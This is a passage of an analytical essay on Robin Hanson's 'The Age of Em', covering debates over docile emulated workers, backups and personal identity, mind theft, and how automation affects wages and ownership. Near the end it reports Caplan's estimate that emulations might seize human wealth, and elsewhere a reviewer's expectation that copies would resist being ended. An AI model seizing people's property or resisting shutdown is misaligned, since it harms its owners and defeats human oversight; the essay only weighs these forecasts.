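Hanson often reasons that because emulations are copies of people, they will behave as people do. Caplan challenged this inference with his question about robot-like workers in his June 2016 critique for Econlib. What is true of most people may not be true of a thousand people whom employers chose for their obedience, so Caplan thought most of the book's detail was "roughly the opposite of what would really happen". In a shorter assessment for Econlib, he called it silly to talk about emulations' love lives and religion. He argued in another Econlib post (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable, and later compared emulations to farm animals, which people have bred to be docile and nobody expects to rebel.

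Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that employees in rich countries already accept more open ranking and dominance at work than most foragers or farmers would have, yet still have plenty in common with those foragers and farmers. He said the few hundred most productive people alive were the best guide to what emulations would be like, and that none of the productive people he knew were remotely robot-like. But in the conversation with Fitch he partly agreed with Caplan, saying that farming and then large organizations had made people more docile, that schools reward conformists, and that emulations would probably continue the trend and be less creative.

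In a rejoinder to Hanson, Caplan argued that his point about workers who cannot quit also applies to highly skilled jobs. Stalin's nuclear scientists, he wrote, built a bomb quickly under threat of death. One project cannot show how much of that success was due to fear and how much to money, talent or patriotism. The broader history is also disputed. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) found Hanson's survey of slavery research too hasty and some of its statements wrong.

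In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also argued that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either be volunteers who expected decent treatment or die against their will. This makes it less likely that all emulations would be slaves from the start. But a volunteer has no way to enforce a promise of decent treatment once someone else controls the file.

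The two economists also tried to measure how much of the book depends on this dispute. Caplan had said that if employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them, at least 90 percent of the details would be wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan did so in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, and lowered his figure to 80 percent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson went through Caplan's 23 quotations, set four aside and counted disagreement on 12 of the other 19, or 63 percent. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's view of emulations as robot-like, and without those six the figure would be about 31 percent. These percentages reflect one skeptical reader's judgment rather than the book's accuracy, but they suggest that many of its claims, such as those on computer security, have little to do with workers' temperaments.

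Caplan's objection seems strongest for routine work. In other jobs, an employer needs people who will say that a plan is bad. An engineer too meek to reject an unsafe bridge design would be a poor choice to copy.

### How human, and how predictable?

Alexander accepted most of Hanson's economics but doubted that the workers would stay human for long. Emulations have no bodies for drugs to harm, and employers could test changes to the mind on thousands of copies and use backups to restore any that went wrong. He worried especially that a boss who controlled the brain's reward center could make a worker want nothing except to do the task at hand.

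Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that human habits exist because they once helped people compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. He used Alexander as an example. Alexander worked full time as a psychiatrist and also wrote long, careful essays, and Hanson doubted that drugs to narrow Alexander's attention would make him more productive overall.

The reply does not address the reward switch, which is harder to answer because it could leave a worker's skills alone and change only what she wants. Engineers might also soon move beyond small adjustments, because emulation would make research on minds much faster. Researchers running at a thousand times human speed could complete ten years of trials in under four days. His picture of human-like workers may therefore describe only the early part of such an era.

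Alexander also found the book's level of detail strange, noting its two pages on how people will swear. Hanson had cited the engineer John Watkins as a successful forecaster. Watkins made 28 predictions in 1900 about life a century later, and Alexander judged only eight of them even somewhat correct. Watkins had expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander thought Hanson made a similar mistake in assuming that competition would lead people to adopt the best institutions.

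In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review in the journal *Futures*, Baum (2017) found some of Hanson's extrapolation strained. For example, the book cites a popular article on Amazon's data centers to support its claim that emulations would cluster in cities. Baum also thought Hanson had let his own tastes shape the forecast, particularly his long-standing enthusiasm for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He still considered the book a valuable baseline for later work.

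Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that economists understand fairly well why businesses cluster. This is convincing, because the case for cities does not depend on the Amazon article. He also argued that forecasters who expect better machines should expect better institutions too, which is a reason to expect some new institutions but not the particular ones he favors.

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, raised a more general problem in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, which is that added detail can make a scenario more compelling but less likely to come true exactly. Hanson accepts this and puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. He still expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent overall. He told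 Fitch that he almost never combines several details to reach a further conclusion, so readers can reject many of them and keep the rest.

Arithmetic partly supports him. If ten independent predictions each have a 70 percent chance of being right, there is only about a 3 percent chance that all ten are right, but on average seven should be. The predictions about love, friendship and status may not be independent, however, because they could all fail together if engineers learn to redesign minds.

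### What would hold for designed AI

Caplan thinks emulations and designed AI would differ only modestly, because employers would copy robot-like people. Even if he is right, predictions that follow from copying alone would still hold. Sandberg similarly found that the economic arguments hold fairly well for both kinds of digital mind. Predictions about feelings depend more on the kind of mind. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science writer John Horgan, Hanson said that programmers can write desires into a program explicitly, while emulations inherit theirs from human evolution. Developers of today's language models have less exact control, since they shape behavior through training.

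| Prediction | Cause | Does it hold for designed AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A few trained minds do most jobs | One trained mind can fill any number of openings | Yes |
| Short-lived copies do most tasks | They work while fresh and need no hardware for rest | Partly: software does not tire, so that saving disappears, but ending a copy after its task still frees hardware |
| Whole teams start and end together | Colleagues need to remember the same events | Partly: AI agents on a project need shared records, but there may be no friendships to protect |
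| Copy families finance and vouch for members | Members trust each other and share a reputation | Only the shared reputation |
| Rank follows speed | Fast and slow minds work together poorly, and people care about status | Speeds would differ, but nothing would turn them into social classes |
| Love, friendship and rivalry continue | Emulations inherit human feelings | Not unless training produces something similar |

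For designed AI, the closest equivalent to a copy family is all the running copies of one model. They have the same skills and tend to make the same mistakes, so a customer who finds a serious error in one copy's work has reason to check the work of the others. But the copies own nothing, so the customer would have to seek any compensation from the company that built the model or the business that used it.

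## Backups, long lives and moving a mind between bodies

An engineer whose firm makes and ends 99 copies of her every day would think about death differently from anyone alive now. Fatal accidents would also matter less to her, because she could restart from a backup and lose only what she had experienced since the last save. Hanson argued in 1994 that a soldier with a recent backup need not fear death, and that the soldier's commander would lose bodies and brains but no experience or skill. In his later book, Hanson adds that courts could consult a defendant's archived copy to find out what the defendant knew or intended at the time.

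Restarting a mind from a backup is possible only if a mind can stop completely and then resume, and human brains provide some evidence that it can. According to *Structural brain preservation*, surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops, without a major effect on long-term memory or personality. Short-term memory is probably more fragile because it seems to depend on continuing activity, but an emulation's backup could record that activity along with the structure. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes worms that still showed a learned behavior after being frozen and revived, though no independent team has repeated the experiment and the worm has only about 300 neurons. In both cases the same nervous system restarts, so neither is evidence about whether a copy would be the same individual.

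### Why a long life need not mean a long career

A backup protects a mind from accidents but does not keep it employable. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems, become less flexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so he expects an emulation to fall behind younger ones within a few centuries of its own experienced time. New hardware would not help, because the decline would come from accumulated experience rather than worn-out cells. His prediction is hard to check because nobody has lived that long and human aging mixes the two causes. Today's language models do not age this way because their weights stay fixed while they work, but they go out of date as better models appear.

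A backup can even make an old worker easier to replace. Suppose the engineer saved her state at 50 and is now 300 and slow to learn. Her firm can restart the 50-year-old and train her in the latest methods. The copy family could keep working indefinitely this way, although each member's career would end. (A ruler could use the same method to return to the age of 50 again and again.)

At a thousand times human speed, a 300-year career would take less than four months. io9's interview with Hanson cites this as a reason for such speeds, since a career would then fit roughly into one doubling time of the economy. The fit is loose, because an economy that doubled every month would grow about twelvefold during that career, and the worker would probably have to retrain several times.

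She could then retire to a slower speed. Each hour she experiences would cost about the same, because running cost is roughly proportional to speed, but she would spread her spending over more calendar time, giving her investments longer to grow. Suppose each hour of her experience costs $1 and her investments double every month. To live on the returns at a thousand times human speed, she would need about $1.05 million, enough to pay for 120 years as she experiences them. At human speed she would need only about $1,050, enough to pay for 44 days.

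The interview names low interest rates and upheavals such as wars and revolutions as the main threats to such a retirement. The slower a retiree runs, the more upheavals she meets in each year she experiences. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's estimate that the whole era of emulations might last only a year or two. At a thousandth of human speed, retirement might be cheap and last for the rest of a two-year era, but the retiree would experience less than 18 hours.

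### Is the restored mind the same person?

A backup saves the engineer's life only if the mind that starts from it is her. The philosopher Derek Parfit explored this problem in *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995) with an imaginary machine called the Teletransporter. It destroys a traveler's body on Earth while recording the exact state of every cell, then sends the record by radio to Mars. A second machine there builds a perfect copy, who seems to remember pressing the button on Earth. Some people think the traveler has taken the fastest route to Mars, while others think he has died and someone else now has his memories.

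In another version, the Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves the traveler alive, but he learns while talking to his replica that he is about to die. The replica promises to look after his children and write the book he had planned. Parfit (1987) thought the traveler's prospect was "about as good as ordinary survival". On his view, there is no deeper fact about whether the replica is really the traveler, and what matters is that his memories, character and plans continue. Cian Dorr (2006) asked students whether the traveler's situation would feel like ordinary dying or like losing a few days of memories, which is almost the same question the engineer's short-lived copies face every afternoon.

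In *Mind Uploading* (2014), David Chalmers asks whether a computer model of someone's brain would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. To address the first question, he imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. The person's behavior never changes, so they keep saying that they are conscious. If they did lose consciousness, it would either vanish suddenly when a single neuron was replaced or fade gradually, leaving them badly mistaken about their own experience while otherwise thinking normally. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain. Philosophers who think consciousness requires living tissue reject this conclusion, and the argument also assumes that devices can reproduce everything relevant about a neuron.

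Chalmers gives two opposing arguments about whether a person would survive being moved to a computer. Suppose technicians scan a man named Dave without harming him and create a digital Dave. Most people would say that the biological Dave keeps the house and the friends because he is Dave and the other is a copy. If so, destroying the biological brain should not turn the copy into Dave. Now suppose the technicians instead replace 1 percent of his brain with computer parts each month for 100 months. It is hard to name the month in which he dies, so he seems to survive as a computer. If they speed the process up to hours, then minutes, then seconds, it is hard to say where survival stops. Chalmers leans toward thinking that a person would survive even an instant replacement, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. He considers gradual replacement the safest method.

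These positions differ on what happens when 99 copies of the engineer end at 4:00. If a person can exist only in one particular brain or machine, each copy is a separate person and ending it kills someone. A restored backup would also be a new person.

Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. On such a theory, the engineer could survive a fire because the restored backup would be the only candidate. The short-lived copies would probably fare worse, because if the engineer already continues as the hundredth worker, the other 99 look like separate people whose lives last eight hours.

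Parfit's view comes closest to Hanson's claim that ending a copy is like forgetting a day. At 8:00 in the morning, the engineer can regard all 100 workers as continuing her life, and a copy that ends loses only the hours since then. This is harder to accept at 3:59, when the copy may have an idea it badly wants to pursue. The engineer who goes home that evening won't know about the idea unless the copy put it in its report. Reason's reviewer similarly objects that each copy would be fully aware and have its own identity. The reviewer expects conflict over ending copies, but grants that a copy with only a few hours of computing time could do little to resist.

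Hanson expects selection to favor minds untroubled by ending copies, so most emulations might sincerely agree with Parfit. But their agreement would be poor evidence that he was right, because employers would have stopped copying anyone who disagreed. A cautious firm could store each copy's final state instead of erasing it, so that someone could restart the copy later.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive teletransportation or uploading. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives teletransportation, while 31 percent said the person dies. In 2020, 1,017 philosophers answered a question about uploading, and 54 percent considered it death while 28 percent considered it survival. That year, 35 percent thought a person would survive teletransportation. Doubts that a computer could be conscious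 may partly explain why fewer thought a person would survive uploading.

### What neuroscientists, doctors and the public expect

Nobody alive today can have this kind of backup unless scientists can recover a mind from a brain. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists: 33 specialists in how brains store memories and 279 with links to a computational neuroscience conference. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that a brain preserved almost perfectly with chemicals and cold could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median estimate rose to 62 percent if recordings from the living brain were also available. The median predicted date for the first human emulation was around 2125.

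Those medians obscure a split in opinion. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely a preserved brain was to keep enough information to decode at least some memories, answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. Only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the conference group responded to the invitation, so the sample may not represent the field.

Doctors are somewhat less hopeful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, describes a survey of 334 American doctors about a patient preserved under ideal conditions within minutes of cardiac arrest. The median doctor put the chance of eventual revival at about 25 percent. In a separate question, 47 percent called revival implausible and 28 percent plausible. The author openly hopes that preservation will work and, as Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly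 Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* points out, advises a foundation that promotes research on it. The raw answers are public for anyone to check.

The neuroscientists were judging whether an emulation would behave like the original, not whether it would be the same person. *Why I'm not trying to freeze and revive a mouse*, a blog post by an advocate of brain preservation, acknowledges that many people do not count emulation as revival.

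Surveys of the public have used less precise questions. TechRadar's *Our mind isn't a dataset* reports that in a company's survey of 3,000 people, a third of millennials, a quarter of Generation Z and a tenth of Generation X wanted to preserve themselves using AI. Many of them might be satisfied with an AI that imitates their writing and speech. In another poll, according to Futurism, 19 percent of lower-income Americans said they would want a technology firm to download their minds into a computer.

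### How long it takes to send a mind

Hanson assumed in 1994 that a brain model would need about 10^15 bits of memory, or 125 terabytes. A network link carrying 10^12 bits a second would send a mind of that size in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The traveler would notice nothing if the sending machine paused her first. Colleagues running at a thousand times human speed would wait almost 12 days by their own clocks, compared with more than a year if she took a ten-hour flight.

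A firm could shorten the wait by keeping an old backup of her at the destination and sending only the data that has changed since. If 1 percent had changed, the transfer would take ten seconds, which her fast colleagues would experience as under three hours.

The same limit affects backups. For a mind running at a thousand times human speed, saving every five subjective minutes means saving every 0.3 seconds. In that time the link can carry only 0.03 percent of the mind. If more than that changes between saves, the firm can keep frequent backups only on nearby machines. The engineer might then lose five minutes of experience if one machine burned, but could lose days if fire destroyed the whole building.

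These estimates depend on a guess about how much data a mind contains. If an emulation needed 100 times as much, a full transfer would take 28 hours, which the fast colleagues would experience as more than three years. Designed AI can be much smaller. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each would take 16 seconds to send over the same link.

### Distance, speed and the size of a body

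Hanson bases his distance limits on the fastest human reaction time, about a tenth of a second. People in a virtual meeting would not notice a shorter delay. At a thousand times human speed, the reaction time shrinks to a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light travels 30 kilometers. A remark has to reach the other person and the response has to come back, so the two can be at most 15 kilometers apart. For other speeds,

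greatest distance = 15,000 km ÷ speed

where speed is a multiple of human speed. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in empty space, so the practical limit at a thousand times human speed is closer to 10 kilometers.

A fast mind would also find a human-sized body hard to use. At 260 times human speed, a one-second movement such as lifting a cup would seem to take more than four minutes. A smaller body makes the same movement in less time. If a body is half as tall but has the same shape and materials, its muscles have a quarter of the cross-section and therefore a quarter of the force. Its limbs have an eighth of the mass, so they accelerate twice as fast. They also have half as far to go, so each movement takes half the time. By the same scaling, a body that moves 260 times faster must be about 260 times shorter, which makes a 1.8-meter person about 7 millimeters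 tall.

| Speed compared with a human | Reaction time | Greatest distance for natural conversation | Height of a matching body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km | 1.8 m |
| 16 | 6 milliseconds | 940 km | 11 cm |
| 260 | 0.4 milliseconds | 58 km | 7 mm |
| 1,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 15 km | 1.8 mm |

Heat may make such small bodies unusable. Hanson calculated that the 7-millimeter body would use about 16 watts and would glow like Tinkerbell unless its owner lived underwater. Its skin, about a quarter of a square centimeter, would have to reach roughly 1,500°C to radiate that much heat. He also imagined billions of these people in one high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. One billion would use 16 gigawatts, about the output of 16 large nuclear reactors. Larger, slower bodies would run cooler, especially with reversible computers, which are designed to waste less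 energy.

Most emulations might never need a tiny body. Hanson guesses that about 80 percent of their work would be office work in virtual reality, where a fast manager can look the same size as everyone else. For the rest of the work, emulations would use bodies suited to the job. A worker in a microscopic factory might control a very small body, and the pilot of a supertanker could treat the ship itself as a body, much as drivers now treat their cars.

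### Travel, cities and nature

Workers who can change bodies have little reason to own one. An engineer could load her mind into a rented climbing robot in Lisbon to inspect a bridge in the morning, then into a rented diving robot in Lima to inspect a dam in the afternoon.

Copying would also change migration. When a doctor emigrates today, her town loses a doctor, but an emulated doctor could send a copy abroad and keep working at home. If copies could go wherever they earned most, pay for the same work would tend to even out between places with similar running costs. A government that wanted to keep copies out would have to monitor its data centers as well as its airports. Hanson expects emulations to travel for pleasure by visiting other copies of themselves or swapping places with them.

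Hanson also expects most emulations to live in a few very large cities. Traffic limits the size of human cities because people have to travel to meet. Emulations could meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware, so their cities could grow much larger before crowding outweighed the benefits. The fastest minds would pay for central locations and slower ones would live farther out, although in his book he moves many of the very fastest to the edges. Cooling pipes would fill about half of the city, perhaps carrying ice slurry in and near-boiling water out. Reason's reviewer reports that Hanson expects these cities to be nearer the poles and by the sea, with Norway as a possible first site.

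The distance limit supports only part of this forecast. It gives fast colleagues a reason to live near one another, but many small clusters would work as well as one huge city. A team of 100 who talk mostly among themselves could occupy one building beside a remote hydroelectric dam. A message to the far side of the Earth and back takes about 0.13 seconds, a delay that minds at human speed would hardly notice. To a mind running a thousand times faster, it would feel like a little over two minutes, which is too slow for conversation but fine for email. Huge cities would therefore need some further advantage, such as unplanned contact between teams, that outweighed cheap power and cooling elsewhere.

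Physical goods give fast minds a stronger reason to stay close to their suppliers. A half-hour truck journey feels like about three weeks to a mind running at a thousand times human speed, so Hanson expects production to be very local. He thinks space travel would seem hopelessly slow.

Nature might lose some protection. Hanson argues that people care about nature partly because they fear they would die without it, and a robot would have less reason to fear this. Emulations would not need crops or breathable air, though they would need cooling, materials and power. They would probably inherit the human fondness for forests, but virtual forests might satisfy it. Living in a few dense cities could spare most of the land, though perhaps only briefly. If cities covered one ten-thousandth of the land and their area doubled every month, they would cover all of it in just over 13 months. Denser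 building or legal protection for land would delay this.

### Stealing a mind

A thief who copies an engineer's backup leaves her unchanged, so she may never find out. The thief could put the copy to work and, as Hanson says in io9's interview, torture it for secrets. A credible threat of torture would also give the thief power over the engineer. Her firm could lose what it spent on her training, because the thief can offer the same skills for little more than the cost of running the copy. Police might seize the thief's machines but could not easily prove that they had found every copy.

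Backing up a mind at more sites protects it against loss but can expose it to theft. Suppose each storage site has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of burning down and the same chance of being robbed, with all these risks independent. If the firm keeps backups at three sites instead of one, the chance of losing them all to fire in one year falls to one in a billion, but the chance of at least one robbery rises to about 3 in 1,000. Encryption would help protect stored minds, especially if the firm divided the key among several places. A running mind is harder to protect because the hardware has to process its data. When the engineer rents a body in Lima, she may have to trust its owner with her whole mind.

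Hanson suggested in 1994 that some emulations would prefer a physical body whose skull destroys its contents if anyone breaks in. That would be a desperate measure for a human, but an emulation with a recent backup might lose only a few minutes of memories.

Other minds might let anyone copy them. Hanson calls such minds "open source" and imagines them taking almost any job, with a few restrictions, if the user pays for the hardware. Developers of open-weight models already offer designed AI in a similar way. An employer who could run a competent engineer for the cost of the hardware would pay more for one protected against copying only if that engineer did the job better.

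## The view that people keep their wages or live well on what they own

If Hanson is right that copying pushes pay down to a mind's running cost, people who depend on wages would struggle financially. Some economists think wages need not collapse even when machines can do every job. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, has developed this argument most fully. Hanson and Caplan argue instead that people could lose their wages and still grow rich because they own the shares and land that a booming economy needs. Neither steady wages nor rising share prices would help someone who is too ill to work and owns no shares.

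### What a person's work is worth once computers can do it

Restrepo assumes that developers eventually learn how to automate every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that the world's computing power keeps growing. His model is about designed AI, but it would also apply to emulations because it depends only on how much computing power each job takes.

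He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, is essential to growth. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or academic economics, can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming ruinously expensive. If only people could do some bottleneck job, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until automating it became worthwhile. Computers therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

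Before that point, computers and people need each other, so more computers make each worker more valuable. Afterward, either can do the whole job and their contributions simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is

Y = A × (Q + C₁H₁ + C₂H₂ + …)

where Q is the world's computing power and A is the output from one unit of it. H₁ is the number of people with a particular skill, and C₁ is the computing power it would take to do one such person's work. Each worker earns A × C, the value of the computing power that she saves.

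By a rough calculation, renting enough AI chips to replace one worker would cost between about $55,000 and $5.5 million for a 2,000-hour year. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10^16 and 10^18 useful operations a second. If an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, does 10^15, replacing a worker takes between 10 and 1,000 chips. In October 2026, customers paid about $2.74 an hour to rent one H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

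However, an AI does not have to compute as much as a brain. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) estimates that GPT-4, an older language model, needs at most about 10^13 operations a second for reasoning tasks. If that were enough to do someone's job, an hour of their work would be worth less than 3 cents at today's price for renting computing power.

That rent of $2.74 would not last, because firms would bid up the price of a chip that could do the work of 100 people. In Restrepo's model, software that halves the computing needed for every task doubles each chip's productivity and its rent, measured in goods, while wages stay the same. A worker loses when the computing needed for her own job falls faster than for other jobs.

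Progress so far may well be uneven in this way. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If costs keep falling fastest in such subjects, mathematicians' pay will fall relative to plumbers'.

Wages can stay the same while labor's share of income falls almost to zero. Suppose every worker's wage stays at $55,000. When computers produce as much as people do, output is $110,000 per worker and labor receives half. When computers produce 99 times as much, output is $5.5 million per worker and labor receives 1 percent, with the rest going to the owners of computers. Restrepo cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 operations a second for the world's computing power, compared with about 10^21 today. Eight billion human brains together perform fewer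 than 10^28 operations a second, even on the high estimate of a brain's computing power.

Supplementary work is subject to the same limit. If a potter charged more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace her, someone would automate pottery. People would keep the work only while it paid too little to be worth automating.

### Would workers as a group lose?

Restrepo also proves that, in his model, total wages never drop below their level before AI. If a small cross-section of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much per person as workers did before AI. This move could not raise total output if competitive markets had already put everyone to their most productive use. So the group must have been adding at least that much to output outside the zone, and a competitive market would have paid them what they added.

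The proof covers workers as a group, so individuals could still lose badly. A skill earns a premium while it is the only way to do some essential job, and loses it when AI learns the skill's last remaining task. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful and only the software is missing, each breakthrough spreads at once, and pay can drop suddenly.

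Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), commenting on the model in *Discussion*, doubt that the proof has much bearing on today's workers, because it compares full automation with none and people already work with a great deal of automation. A translator might earn more while software handles routine passages and less once it handles the difficult ones. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines mainly took over workers' most expert tasks. They add that AI's owners might become politically powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth.

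Workers also fare very differently in Jackson and Kanik's model of AI as something people have to build (*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026). As AI improves, total output grows, but pay falls for workers it can replace, such as customer service staff. Pay rises in line with output for doctors and teachers, whom the model assumes AI cannot replace, and the engineers who build AI do even better.

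### Land, energy and the price of food

A zone without AI would need land. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if production depends on scarce resources other than labor and computing power, because the zone would have to compete for them. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, also attributes today's high wages to scarcity. Land was the scarce input in the farming societies that Malthus described. After the Industrial Revolution, labor became scarce instead, and wages rose along with a roughly 20-fold increase in output. Labor would no longer be scarce if machines could do everything people do.

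Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds five people and rents for $1,000 a year, so the land that feeds one person costs $200 a year. A company then offers $500,000 a year to cover the hectare with solar panels for a data center. The land that feeds one person now costs $100,000 a year. A worker who still earns $55,000 can rent as many computer chips as before but can no longer afford food.

A person who owned a fifth of a hectare of land would be fine. Restrepo notes that total income from wages and land would rise even if the supply of land stayed fixed. He adds that people own the land just as they own their labor. That is true of humanity as a whole, but not every person owns land. He also expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage.

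Barnett expects such relief to end once technology approaches its physical limits. He also points out that machines would remove the usual floor under wages. When all workers are human, wages below subsistence eventually kill some of them, and the resulting labor shortage pushes wages back up. If AI can fill the vacancies, there will be no shortage to raise wages.

Barnett gives a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below human subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. He considers the first figure somewhat low, because he is tentatively optimistic that new technology will keep making human work more valuable for a while. Both estimates also allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with people. He expects distrust of AI in management and government to preserve some jobs in the short term. The dates are the weakest part of the forecast, because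 the essay does not estimate when land or energy will become scarce enough to matter.

### Why gains from trade do not guarantee a living

Some economists argue that people will always find work because of comparative advantage, the principle that both sides gain when each specializes in what it gives up least to produce. Suppose an AI can write 100 contracts or translate 100 letters in an hour, while a person can write one contract or translate five letters. The AI is better at both, but it gives up a whole contract for each letter it translates, while the person gives up only a fifth of one. If a letter trades for half a contract, an hour of translating earns the person two and a half contracts instead of the one she could have written. The AI's owner also gains, getting each letter for half a contract instead of a whole one.

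Her wage still depends on what the AI costs. If it costs $1 an hour to run and there are enough copies to do both jobs, translating a letter costs 1 cent. She then earns 5 cents an hour translating, more than the 1 cent she would earn writing contracts. If scarce land has pushed the price of a day's food to $5, she has to work 100 hours to buy it.

Barnett argues against people who cite comparative advantage as a reason not to worry. The principle implies that a worker does better by trading than by refusing to trade, but not that she earns enough to live on. Restrepo adds that the theory does not require both sides to specialize. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it can make both goods and set their relative price, and AI would be the larger partner.

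### Jobs that computers find expensive

Wages would rise much more if machines could never do some essential job. Bara's paper adds this possibility to Restrepo's model, drawing on Moravec's paradox, the observation that movement and perception are harder for computers than logic. If output depends half on mental work and half on physical work, and only people can do some essential part of the physical work, labor keeps half of all income however much computing power grows. Wages then rise as fast as output.

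If physical work can be automated, but only with a very large amount of computing power, labor's share still eventually falls to zero unless computing power stops growing. In Bara's numerical example, computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. AI takes over mental work after 11.5 years, which cuts labor's share from 100 percent to 50 percent, and physical work after 92 years, which cuts it to zero.

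These dates are unreliable. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations a second, but the example uses 10^22 a year, about 30 million times less. The example also counts only about half a million full-time workers. The more useful result is that labor's long-run share depends on whether an essential job is impossible to automate or just costly to automate.

People may keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since few fans would pay to watch a machine struggle. They also note that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and entertainment. If customers insist on human nurses or teachers, wages in those jobs could keep rising, as in Hanson's growth model.

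Other jobs may stay with people for a long time because automating them costs too much. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that employing people for visual inspection tasks that computers can already do will make financial sense for decades, even if automation gets 50 percent cheaper every year. They also warn that chips are improving more slowly. The performance of standard processors rose 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018, though the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. Epoch AI has measured much faster price declines, but benchmarks leave out the cost of fitting a system to a particular workplace.

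### Living on what people own

Hanson expects the wages of ordinary humans to disappear. In a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he wrote that all humans would soon have to retire, but that together they would be rich and quickly get richer. He reasons that humans own everything that an economy of emulations would start from.

Caplan thinks this makes it odd to call humans marginalized. He wrote for Econlib that if foragers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginalized, because they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". In a rejoinder (Econlib, 2016), he asked whether anyone should feel sorry for General Motors' main shareholders because they don't assemble cars. He also complained that *The Age of Em* hardly discusses what these newly rich people would do, including how many children they would have and how they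 would compete for status.

Rapid growth would make small savings valuable. If $10,000 in shares kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth about $41 million after a year. But this growth wouldn't help people who had no savings, and some people would own assets that lost value. For example, shares in a company that trains human accountants might become worthless as the economy took off.

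Ownership today is very unequal. *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, as saying that the top 1 percent of American households hold more wealth than the bottom 90 percent, and that 40 percent of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets. BlackRock would profit if more people invested, and the figures are for one of the world's richest countries. Hanson himself wrote on Overcoming Bias that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages. Humans could therefore be very rich on average while many had no income at all.

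In *Life after work*, an essay for the automation company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect governments to support people who own nothing. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce but most welfare benefits go only to citizens, whose minimum pension is more than $5,700 a month. They also note that rich countries have spent a growing share of income on social programs for a century. They calculate that if American output grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

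In Qatar, the benefits depend on citizenship, and a country with no AI industry to tax might be more like the countries Qatar's migrants come from. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge the danger to people who own almost nothing, and claim it is small only for citizens of rich democracies. Their $150,000 figure also depends on tax revenue keeping up with output, even though much of today's revenue comes from wages.

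The history of taxation is another reason for caution. In his Overcoming Bias post *Em Redistribution*, Hanson notes that most big increases in top tax rates over the past two centuries followed wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served. The top American rate jumped from 15 to 67 percent in 1917. Apart from such wars, increases had no clear link to a country's wealth, its democracy or its ruling party. This evidence covers top tax rates, not welfare spending as a whole, but it suggests that governments have taxed the rich most readily when they needed ordinary people to fight. A government that no longer needs soldiers or workers might feel less pressure to do so.

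People who live on what they own also need emulations to respect their property. Hanson calls it a "reasonable hope" that emulations would leave human wealth alone, as workers today leave retirees' savings alone. Seizing it could damage the legal and financial systems that protect emulations' own savings, and many emulations would have social ties to humans. Caplan replied that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance of a seizure within one human year would be around 40 percent.

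That figure implies about 100 generations a year, all equally likely to turn on humans. But the risk might fall as each generation inherited a working system. Hanson replied that he was offering a hope, not a guarantee. Caplan doesn't expect the seizure either, because he thinks employers would copy only docile minds.

### Shares and insurance for people without savings

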